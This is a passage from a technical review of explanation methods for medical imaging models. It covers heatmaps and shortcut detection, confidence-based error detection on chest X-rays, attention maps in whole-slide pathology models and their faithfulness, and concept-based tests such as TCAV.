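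A developer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. To test this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of flawed and sound models on clean images. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its heatmaps gave little sign of the flaw. It was 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. Even that difference would be hard to use, because a developer normally has no sound version of the model for comparison, and Arun and colleagues found that heatmaps can differ greatly between two networks trained separately on the same data.

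Blurring the background was harder still to detect. All four methods struggled even when the researchers knew about the blur and looked for it.

The paper also includes a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 to 5. Participants who got no explanation gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts, so the heatmaps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Only participants who were warned and also used TCAV, which tests a model for a concept the user names, rejected it, with a median of 2. People who know X-rays well might do better with medical images, but expertise in anatomy wouldn't obviously help them spot a shortcut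 such as a blurred background.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its method also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A positive result would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but someone with only one model would still have to find that information.

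Sorting many heatmaps at once may be more practical than inspecting them one by one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes methods that cluster similar heatmaps and show the clusters to an expert. If a few hundred heatmaps all highlight the same corner, the expert can see the pattern without having guessed it beforehand. This fits Janizek's advice to look at many images, but it still works only if the shortcut has a location in the image.

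### What the model's confidence can catch

The usual starting point for finding errors on individual patients is the model's confidence. The software computes a confidence score for each prediction and sends those below a chosen cutoff to a person. The simplest score is the probability the model gives to its own answer.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue images. None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the simplest one, even those that required training several networks. On every dataset, the scores could separate correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC above 0.75, which is well above chance. But when the cutoff sent 20% of correct predictions to a person for review, many errors on most datasets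 still went undetected.

A confidence score can help detect wrong predictions even if its values are inaccurate, because only their order matters. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models, one whose confidence always equalled its true chance of being right and an overconfident one that compressed the same values into the range from 0.9 to 1. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors. A doctor who took the overconfident model's scores literally would badly overestimate its accuracy, but a hospital could catch the same errors by moving the cutoff.

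Confidence is less useful for detecting wrong predictions when the images change. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) studied "silent failures", wrong predictions made with high confidence. They ranked predictions by confidence, discarded the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the error rate of the remaining predictions over all the steps. For chest X-rays, this average was 15.3% at the hospitals that had supplied the training data and 23.1% at new ones. The average also rises when a model makes more errors, even if its confidence detects them equally well, so the difference does not measure confidence alone. The best alternative, which averages several runs of the network with some units switched off at random, lowered the figure at new hospitals only to 22.1%.

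Newer studies of everyday photographs have mixed results. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) note that the usual confidence score ignores many of the network's internal features, so an unusual image can score the same as an ordinary one. Their score also checks how typical those features are for the predicted class, and it did at least as well as the usual one in 382 of 385 tests with changed images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also combined confidence with the distance between features and found no improvement, although it tested only images similar to the training data. In medical imaging, a benchmark cited by *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found that no single score was best across different kinds of change. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for models that answer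 written questions about medical images.

A model's confidence score is therefore an imperfect way to detect errors, but it is hard to improve on. A heatmap is useful as a warning only if it catches errors that the confidence score misses.

### Do heatmaps add anything to confidence?

Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on NIH chest X-rays, then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer for each of twelve findings on every X-ray, or eight findings on the Stanford X-rays, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model.

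The main analysis covered flags, which are findings that a model reported as present. Depending on the model and hospital, 47% to 66% of flags were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

For confidence, the researchers used the distance between the model's probability $p$ and its decision threshold $t$, measured in log-odds:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A finding is flagged when this margin is positive. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a probability of 0.25 gives a margin of 0.29 and a probability of 0.8 gives 2.77. The researchers also ran each model on a mirror image of the X-ray and treated a large difference between the two outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

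They summarised each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

Software defined the region by outlining the lungs and heart and adding a small border. Enrichment is the share of the attribution that falls in this region divided by the share of the image the region covers. If 64% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, the enrichment is 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. Hospitals frame the chest differently, and without the division a tightly cropped X-ray would score higher just because the region fills more of the image. A heatmap scores low if it highlights a text marker in the corner and high if it highlights any part of the lungs or heart.

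The heatmaps' hit rate at Stanford was at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. In Hanoi, the heatmaps' rate was 0.327 for the convolutional network and 0.224 for the transformer.

The researchers then measured how well each score separated correct flags from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROCs for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM. Its last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already used the margin and the mirror-image check.

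| Hospital | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at the two American hospitals. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but less so than the margin. For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 at every hospital.

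The detectors in the last column had used half of the NIH test patients to learn how to weigh the scores, as a vendor might calibrate a product before selling it elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues could rule out any gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. This is a strong negative result because the study was large enough to detect an improvement too small to matter in practice.

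### Why the heatmap check failed in Hanoi

Adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse in Hanoi, even though enrichment alone was informative there. The detector had learned from the NIH data that, at a given confidence, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more likely to be correct, so the detector adjusted for concentration in the wrong direction.

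The reversal appeared with LIME and SHAP as well as Grad-CAM. The AUROC of the convolutional network's enrichment was 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and 0.454 and 0.556 with SHAP. At Stanford, the AUROC with LIME was 0.411, so predictions with more concentrated maps were more often wrong.

Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose heatmaps are always concentrated for flags of an enlarged heart and diffuse for flags of lung scarring. If the heart flags are mostly right at one hospital and the scarring flags mostly wrong, concentrated heatmaps will seem to predict correct answers, even though concentration doesn't predict them within either finding. At a hospital where the heart flags are mostly wrong, the relationship reverses. When the researchers looked at each finding separately, the convolutional network's enrichment predicted correct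 answers better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital, while the margin did so in 14. The transformer's enrichment did so in none of 23.

Recalibrating the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction of the rule but produced no reliable improvement for flags. After recalibration, however, enrichment raised the AUROC for detecting missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. A hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use them to adjust thresholds and confidence scores instead.

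A heatmap wouldn't show that a model's decision threshold is wrong. At Stanford, for example, the convolutional network could still rank X-rays by their likelihood of showing oedema, with an AUROC of 0.83. But at the threshold chosen for NIH, its sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, so it missed almost every case. A new threshold could fix much of this.

The margin was more useful than enrichment for choosing which flags to trust. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

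### Convincing heatmaps for wrong answers

A confident false positive usually has a convincing heatmap because the same evidence produces both. Suppose two ribs cross and look like a nodule. The network's filters respond strongly at that spot, which raises the nodule score and brightens the heatmap there. For the convolutional network, the link is exact because the values in the class activation map add up to the score. The bright spot lies inside the lung, where a real nodule would be, so a radiologist has no reason to find the location odd.

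A heatmap could expose this error only if the radiologist looked at the highlighted spot and recognised the ribs. The radiologist would then catch the mistake by reading the X-ray, with the heatmap only showing where to look. That may be useful, but it is different from judging the prediction by whether its heatmap looks reasonable.

*LENS* found that mammography heatmaps peaked inside the boxes radiologists had drawn around lesions far more often when the prediction was correct. But a new mammogram has no such box, so a developer can't use the peak's distance from the lesion as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

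In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, some of the supposed false positives at NIH were probably real findings with missing labels, because the NIH labels are noisy. The heatmaps for these findings would resemble those of correct flags, which makes enrichment look less informative than it is. Noisy labels can't explain the results at Stanford and in Hanoi, where groups of radiologists had agreed on the labels.

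Summarizing each heatmap with a single measure is a more serious limitation. Enrichment measures only whether the attribution is concentrated on the chest. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags scored below 1, the score of an evenly spread heatmap, so there were few stray heatmaps to detect. Enrichment would also give a good score to a pneumothorax heatmap that highlighted the middle of the heart, which a radiologist would reject at once. A measure specific to each finding might do better, as might the disagreement between heatmap methods, which was large in this study. The researchers also didn't test explanation methods designed for transformers.

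The study also had no human readers, so it can't show what radiologists would do with these heatmaps at a new hospital. However, the paper cites a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

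## How are predictions from whole-slide pathology images explained?

A chest X-ray network takes in the whole image at once, usually after shrinking it. Shrinking a whole-slide image enough to fit such a network would erase the cells. *DTFD-MIL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of whole-slide images as 100 million to 10 billion pixels, so the largest have about 200,000 times as many pixels as CheXNet's input.

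The labels also cause difficulties, because hospital records give a diagnosis for the whole slide rather than for each part of it, and outlining every patch of tumour by hand is expensive. A lymph node slide may be labelled "metastasis" because of a tumour deposit that covers a tiny part of the tissue, while other labels depend on tissue all over the slide. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) point out in *xMIL* that a gene mutation can alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, and that a model may have to consider these together. Evidence for a prediction can also conflict, for example when a slide shows both a strong immune response, which favours longer survival, and an aggressive growth pattern, which favours shorter survival.

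An explanation therefore has to account for how thousands of tiles produced a single answer, when nobody ever labelled the tiles.

### From tiles to a slide score

The usual design is attention-based multiple-instance learning. Software first finds the tissue on the slide and cuts it into tiles, typically 256 by 256 pixels. At a common magnification, each tile is about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The slides Hense and colleagues used had 10,454 tiles on average.

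An encoder, a network already trained on other images, then converts each tile $k$ into a list of numbers $h_k$. UNI, a popular encoder for tissue, replaces the 196,608 colour values in each tile with 1,024 numbers. Researchers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train only the later steps.

The next step gives each tile a raw attention score $u_k$ and converts the raw scores to attention weights $a_k$ with the softmax formula:

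$$u_k = w^\top\big(\tanh(V_1 h_k) \odot \sigma(V_2 h_k)\big), \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $w$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ contain learned numbers, $\tanh$ maps values to between −1 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. For three tiles with raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

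The model uses these weights to average the tiles' features into one list for the slide, and a final layer converts that list to the slide score:

$$F = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad z = v^\top F + b$$

Training uses the error in the slide score to adjust the final layer and the attention weights together. The model receives no other information about which tiles matter.

### How attention maps became standard

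Earlier slide models often kept only the tile with the highest score. This makes a prediction simple to explain, since one tile determines it, but the model learns from only one tile per slide and so needs a great many slides. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) replaced this rule with attention in CLAM, a free software package that did much to make attention maps common. CLAM has a separate set of attention weights for each possible diagnosis, whereas the standard design has one set for all of them. It also uses the most and least attended tiles as extra training examples, as if someone had labelled them.

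With fewer than 2,000 slides per task, CLAM reached an AUROC of 0.991 for distinguishing three types of kidney cancer, 0.956 for two types of lung cancer and 0.953 for finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. CLAM makes a heatmap by colouring each tile by its attention weight and laying the colours over the slide. Lu and colleagues found that the bright areas matched features that pathologists use for diagnosis, and that the maps separated tumour from normal tissue although nobody had outlined either. They described the maps as showing the "relative contribution and importance of every tissue region", but attention weights do not measure how much each region contributed to the prediction.

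### Why a high weight can mean a small contribution

Since the final layer is linear, each tile has its own score, $s_k = v^\top h_k$, and the slide score is the weighted average of the tile scores plus the constant:

$$z = \sum_k a_k s_k + b$$

A tile's contribution is $a_k s_k$, but the attention map shows only $a_k$. Suppose the three tiles above have scores of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, and $b$ is 0. The slide score is then 0.06 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.56.

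| Tile | Attention weight | Tile score | Contribution | Slide score without the tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.73 |

The attention map is brightest on tile 1, but tile 2 contributes ten times as much to the prediction. Tile 3 is evidence against the diagnosis, which the map cannot show because attention weights are never negative.

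The last column comes from deleting a tile and letting softmax rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. Without tile 2, the weights of the other two become 0.86 and 0.14, and the score drops to about −0.06. Without tile 1, the score more than doubles. With $b$ at 0, the new score after deleting tile $k$ is

$$z_{-k} = \frac{z - a_k s_k}{1 - a_k}$$

which is lower than $z$ only if the tile's score was above the slide's average. Tile 1 contributes a little to the sum but drags the average down, so its contribution is positive and yet deleting it raises the score. Anyone who reports that a region "supports" a prediction should specify which of the two they computed.

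### Bright spots on slides with no tumour

The softmax weights of a slide's tiles always sum to 1, even when the slide contains nothing of interest. The software then usually rescales the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If 10,000 tiles have weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011, the heatmap still runs from the darkest colour to the brightest.

Zhang and colleagues trained a standard attention model to find lymph node metastases and reported that its attention maps always had strong bright regions on tumour-free slides. They instead treated the model as an image classifier, with tiles in place of positions, and applied Grad-CAM. For a linear final layer, the Grad-CAM formula reduces to the contribution $a_k s_k$. They computed this contribution for each class and converted the results to a tumour probability for each tile, and most of the false bright regions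 disappeared.

The published comparison covers parts of only five slides, though, and it favours the new method. Zhang and colleagues left out tiles with a probability near 0.5 from their own maps, because these tiles carry little information, but did not filter the attention maps in a similar way.

### Explanations with a plus and a minus sign

Additive models compute a separate output for each tile and sum these outputs to get the slide score, so using them as the tiles' contributions gives an explanation that is faithful by construction. An ordinary attention model with a linear final layer already has this property, as the three-tile example shows. The additive design matters when the layers after the averaging are more complicated.

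The additive model performs worse when the evidence depends on combinations of tiles. Hense and colleagues tested this with sets of handwritten digits in place of tiles. In one task, a set was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 2 counted as evidence only if the set also contained a 1 or a 3. The additive model had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for ordinary attention and 0.92 for a transformer that lets tiles exchange information. In another task, a set was positive if it contained more kinds of "positive" digits than "negative" ones. The additive model scored 0.89, and the others scored 0.97 and 0.98. A laboratory may not want to give up that much accuracy for an exact explanation.

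The researchers knew which digits counted for and against each answer, so they could also score the explanations. On the second task, the ordinary model's attention weights scored 0.45, barely above the 0.42 for random numbers. The researchers had adapted LRP to slide models by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, and this version scored 0.91. In the three-tile example, it would give contributions of 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10.

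*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair attention by training a second set of attention weights that must stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction. The first map then marks tissue that supports the diagnosis, and the second marks tissue that would count against it if given more weight. On the consecutive-digits task, the two maps together scored 84.6 out of 100 for identifying both kinds of evidence, compared with 61.5 for ordinary attention. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, which treated low attention in the ordinary model as evidence against the label, although low attention does not mean that. For supporting evidence alone, CAR-MIL scored 85.7 and ordinary attention 76.9, and on a second task they scored the same.

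### Which slide heatmaps are faithful?

Real slides have no ground truth for how relevant each tile is, so Hense and colleagues ran a deletion test on the tiles. A slide model accepts any number of tiles, so tiles can be removed without putting black or blurred filler in their place. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better), first for an ordinary attention model and then for a transformer. "Single" means running the slide model on one tile at a time and using its output as that tile's attribution.

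| Method | Lymph node metastasis | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Single | 0.61 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.51 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.24 |

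Deleting tiles at random hardly matters until few are left, because slides contain so much repeated tissue. LRP did best in every column. The researchers were testing their own method, but most of its margins over attention are large. Attention was close to useless for HPV (human papillomavirus, which causes some head and neck cancers) and weak for lung cancer type in the transformer. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention is not faithful outside simple tumour detection. Their results are slightly more favourable to attention than that, since it beat both Single and integrated gradients for TP53 in the transformer. But a user can't tell from an attention map whether it is faithful.

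Single can also mislead. In the three-tile example, it would return the tile scores 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 whatever the attention weights were, so a tile with a high score but almost no weight would look important. In the transformer, it can fail completely. On one slide, the model's probability of HPV was close to 0, but every tile run alone gave a probability between 0.95 and 0.97.

Members of the same group repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested six methods on ten datasets, with three model designs and two encoders. They deleted the tiles twice, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the curves:

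$$A = \int_0^1 \big[p_{\text{lowest first}}(q) - p_{\text{highest first}}(q)\big]\,dq$$

where $q$ is the share of tiles deleted. A random order should score about 0, so the number means something without a separate baseline. Attention maps failed to reflect the model's behaviour in almost all cases. Single, LRP and integrated gradients consistently did best, but the choice among them depended on the model design and the type of task.

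Integrated gradients is a surprising member of that group, since in 2024 it did no better than random deletion on the transformer for three of the four tasks. The newer study used different encoders and a more general version of the transformer, and either change could explain the different result. A laboratory can choose a method more safely by running the deletion test on its own model than by relying on a published ranking, and the test needs no outlines from pathologists.

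Deleting tiles also takes little compute, because the encoder's output for each tile is already on disk and only the small model on top has to be rerun. Some perturbation methods that sample combinations of tiles are still impractical, because the number of runs they need grows with the square of the number of tiles. For 10,454 tiles, that is about 109 million runs.

A heatmap for a prediction other than a class also needs a reference value, which the user has to choose. If a model estimates the activity of a gene as 7, tissue can only raise or lower that estimate relative to the reference. Attention maps have no reference value, and they look the same whether the tissue raised the estimate or lowered it.

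### Cutting the tumour out of the slide

Deletion can also test a specific hypothesis about a model. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIPPO, which removes chosen tiles from a slide or adds tiles from elsewhere. Removing a tumour's tiles tests whether they are necessary for a positive prediction, and adding them to a tumour-free slide tests whether they are sufficient. Generating realistic replacement tissue within a gigapixel image is much harder, though *SCALE* (2026) is an early attempt at producing altered whole-slide images.

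The team trained models to detect breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, using six encoders. The best model built on UNI had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 1.00 on the test slides. The team then deleted every tile that touched a pathologist's outline of the tumour. A model that relies on tumour cells should classify all of these edited slides as negative. The UNI model classified only 73% of them as negative, and 59% of those that had contained large metastases.

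Measuring accuracy on unaltered slides could not have revealed this, because slides with metastases still contain their tumours. When the team also removed wider and wider margins around the tumour, the UNI model gave more negative predictions, so it was probably responding to changes that the metastasis causes in nearby tissue, though tumour cells just outside the outlines could also explain the result. Relying on either is less serious than relying on a hospital's text marker. But a model that depends on the surrounding tissue could miss a small metastasis that hasn't changed it yet, or give a false positive when something else causes similar changes.

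Models built on four of the other encoders did better on this test, calling 86% to 92% of the altered slides negative. But a model can also pass by missing tumours, so it makes sense to read this figure together with its balanced accuracy on the unaltered slides. One of the four, built on the encoder RetCCL, had a balanced accuracy of just 0.769.

HIPPO can also delete the most attended tiles, or search for the tiles whose removal changes the prediction most. In models that predict the course of breast cancer and melanoma, high-attention regions sometimes shifted the predicted outlook in the opposite direction from what a reader would expect, as tile 1 does in the example. The search found regions more strongly tied to the prediction than those found by attention. For IDH mutations in glioma, it was also better than attention at finding the tissue that caused false negatives.

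### Can a few tiles stand in for the slide?

No pathologist will review 10,000 tiles, so some systems present a short list of tiles, often after a first filter has discarded most of the slide. The list is a fair explanation only if the model makes roughly the same prediction from those tiles alone. *CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this check goes wrong.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 for the full slide, 0.60 for the tiles that pass the filter and 0.62 for the final list. The probability for the list differs by 0.02 from that for the filtered tiles, but by 0.18 from that for the full slide. The larger difference is the relevant one because the doctor asked about the full slide.

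The study reduced each slide to at most 1,024 tiles and then to 32. It counted a success when the predicted class stayed the same and the probabilities changed by no more than 0.05. It compared a filter that kept the tiles with the largest feature values to one that kept tiles at random. For TP53 mutations in lung cancer, the feature-value filter alone shifted the prediction by 0.16 to 0.23 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the random filter. Measuring success against the prediction from the filtered tiles instead of the full slide raised the feature-value filter's success rate by 16 to 45 percentage points.

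Changing the measure reversed which filter performed better in four of 15 comparisons. The same filter performed better in two, and the difference was too small or uncertain to pick a better filter in the other nine. The final 32 tiles were chosen at random from the filtered set, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a carefully chosen list could perform. The results do suggest that evidence for TP53 is spread widely, since a random sample of tissue preserved the prediction better than a selective one.

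### Does the arrangement of the tissue matter to the model?

The formulas above contain no tile positions, so an ordinary attention model gives exactly the same score if the tiles are shuffled. When a heatmap's colours follow the edge of a tumour, a pathologist may assume that the model recognised an invading edge, but the colours alone don't show this.

Other models take in tile positions through transformers or graphs that link neighbouring tiles. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, kept every tile but scrambled its coordinates to test whether these models use position. Several models' AUROC barely changed on breast cancer slides, where the arrangement of cells helps to distinguish the subtypes.

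Li and Su confirmed the problem with artificial images made of digits. When the label depended on which digits were present, an ordinary attention model scored 0.998 and a transformer 0.995. When it depended only on whether five particular digits were close together, they scored 0.505 and 0.532, roughly chance. The attention model could not have learned this pattern, but the transformer could have and didn't. Li and Su attribute the transformer's failure to how it was trained. They argue that the mix of tissue types predicts most labels fairly well, so once a model has learned the mix, too little error remains for it to learn layout. Their own model trains one part on the mix, freezes it, and then trains a second part on the remaining errors. It scored 0.987 on the layout task.

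The gains on real slides were much smaller. For grading prostate cancer, which depends on how glands form, the AUROC rose from 0.931 with ordinary attention to 0.943. A single tile may show enough of a gland for the encoder to capture its shape, so a model may do well without using the tiles' positions. When a model does use them, deleting tiles changes the neighbourhood of those that remain, which makes experiments like HIPPO's harder to interpret.

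Heatmaps also don't show how the model combined its evidence. Two bright regions might each be enough for the diagnosis, or both might be necessary. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable rules, such as "tumour and dense immune cells".

### Stain, scanner and hospital

Laboratories dye tissue to make cells visible. The strength of the dye and the thickness of the sections vary between laboratories, and the recorded colours vary between scanners. These differences can alter the features that the encoder extracts from a tile.

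Because of softmax, a change in one tile's raw attention score changes the weights of all the tiles. Suppose a blot of heavy stain raises the raw attention score of tile 3 from 0 to 1 but doesn't change its tile score. The three weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, and the slide score drops from 0.56 to 0.33. Tiles 1 and 2 get dimmer on the map, although the tiles themselves haven't changed.

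Innani and colleagues warn that gradient heatmaps are sensitive to scanner, stain and institution, and want evaluators to check that explanations stay stable across scanners and stains. Studies more often check whether accuracy stays stable. Lu and colleagues tested CLAM on about 400 slides from a Boston hospital that had supplied no training data. The AUROC fell slightly for kidney cancers (to 0.973) and metastases (to 0.934) and rose for lung cancers (to 0.975). This is good evidence that the predictions transferred, but a model can stay accurate while its attention shifts to other parts of the slide.

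*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares a high-attention tile with similar tiles from normal tissue and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The method corrects for the fact that the model already selected the tile for being unusual. Without this correction, the test would give too many false positives. It can rule out a high-attention tile that is just normal tissue. A stain artefact might still pass, since it does differ from normal tissue. The test also doesn't measure whether the tile affected the prediction.

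A heatmap may not reveal a shortcut when the model is relying on features of the tumour itself. According to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?*, a 2026 study by Dawood and colleagues found that models predicting molecular biomarkers from slides often became less accurate when correlations they had relied on were absent. For example, if a mutation is more common in aggressive tumours, a model could predict it by recognising aggressive tumours in general. Its heatmap would highlight the tumour, as a pathologist would hope, but it would look just as sensible for an aggressive tumour without the mutation. The researchers conclude that such models can't yet replace molecular tests, though they may help decide whom to test first.

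### How pathologists have checked the maps

The most common check is for a pathologist to judge whether the highlighted tissue makes sense as a basis for the prediction. Hense and colleagues did this for a model that predicts HPV infection, using LRP maps that showed evidence for infection in red and evidence against it in blue. On one slide that the model wrongly called negative, the map was red along the tumour's border and blue inside it. The pathologist found more immune cells at the border, which are a known but unreliable sign of HPV. So the model had treated this sign as evidence of infection, but other evidence outweighed it. The slide's attention map didn't separate the two areas. On another slide, where the model falsely predicted HPV, the red areas were an unusual tumour that resembled an infected one, with small dark cells and many immune cells.

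These readings are more informative than a bright spot on a tumour, but they come from a handful of slides, and the pathologist saw the map before interpreting the tissue. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, because an expert can find a reason for almost any highlighted region. For HPV or a gene mutation, there is often no agreed region that the map should mark.

Preference studies have a similar limit. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) introduced CytoMap, which marks evidence at the scale of cells. Most slide heatmaps mark evidence only by tile, and a tile can contain dozens of cells of several kinds. Eight pathologists from two countries consistently preferred CytoMap to other displays. Their preference is evidence that the maps are readable and plausible, but pathologists can't tell by looking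 at a map whether it shows what the model relied on.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues checked heatmaps against laboratory measurements instead of relying on visual judgment. They trained a model to predict a gene's activity from slides, using one laboratory measurement for each whole sample. They then compared its heatmaps with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many separate points in the tissue, and found that the two could correlate. The training data didn't include these local measurements, so a match suggests that the model had learned something about where the gene is active. The check is still a proof of concept, and it works only when a laboratory can measure the predicted property point by point.

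## Can concepts, examples or altered images explain what heatmaps cannot?

A heatmap can highlight a breast mass without showing whether the network responded to its size, its brightness or its edge. The edge matters to a radiologist because thin lines radiating from a mass (spicules) are a typical sign of cancer. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to dating a vase. Highlighting the vase explains the answer "vase", but highlighting its pattern doesn't show why a model called it Roman. Location can be even less informative in pathology. *SCALE* points out that if a model calls a slide of colon tissue normal, the evidence is the whole slide, and a heatmap may highlight all of it.

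Other explanations are meant to identify the property a network relies on, using named concepts, past cases, altered images or features that the network has learned. They can reveal things that a heatmap can't, but each depends on something extra, such as a set of example images or an image generator, which can mislead even when the network is sound.

### Testing a trained model for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects images that show a concept, such as bleeding in the retina, and images that don't. The network processes both sets, and the software records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes in one chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular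 to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from images with bleeding.

For an image $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the method computes how the class score $z$ would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a z \cdot v$$

With two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. Unlike a heatmap, which describes one image, it describes the whole class.

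Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if they have no concept in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images as the counterexamples. They keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic damage to the retina from 0 to 4. They tested the six kinds of lesion that doctors use for grading. For each kind, they used 45 images containing the lesion and 20 sets of 45 images without it. For grade 1, the network was most sensitive to microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. This fits the diagnostic criteria, under which microaneurysms are the only abnormality at that grade. For grade 2, abnormal small vessels within the retina scored highest,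 although doctors mainly associate them with grade 3.

It is hard to say whether the grade 2 result reflects a flaw in the network or in the vector. A vector represents whatever separates the two sets of images, which may not be the concept the user intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes ranked highest, so the vector had probably captured business clothing. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors can overlap with one another, have different effects in different layers, and depend on where in the image the concept appears. Storås and Sundgaard reduced the overlap by balancing the other lesions between their two sets of images.

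The TCAV score also ignores the size of the effect. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 10, so a concept could get a perfect score of 1 while barely affecting the model's output for any image. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), this yes-or-no counting can make the scores vary widely between runs. TCAV also tests only the concepts somebody supplies, so it is unlikely to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

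### Predicting the findings first

A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the network. One part, $g$, predicts a list of findings from the image, and another part, $f$, predicts the diagnosis from that list alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

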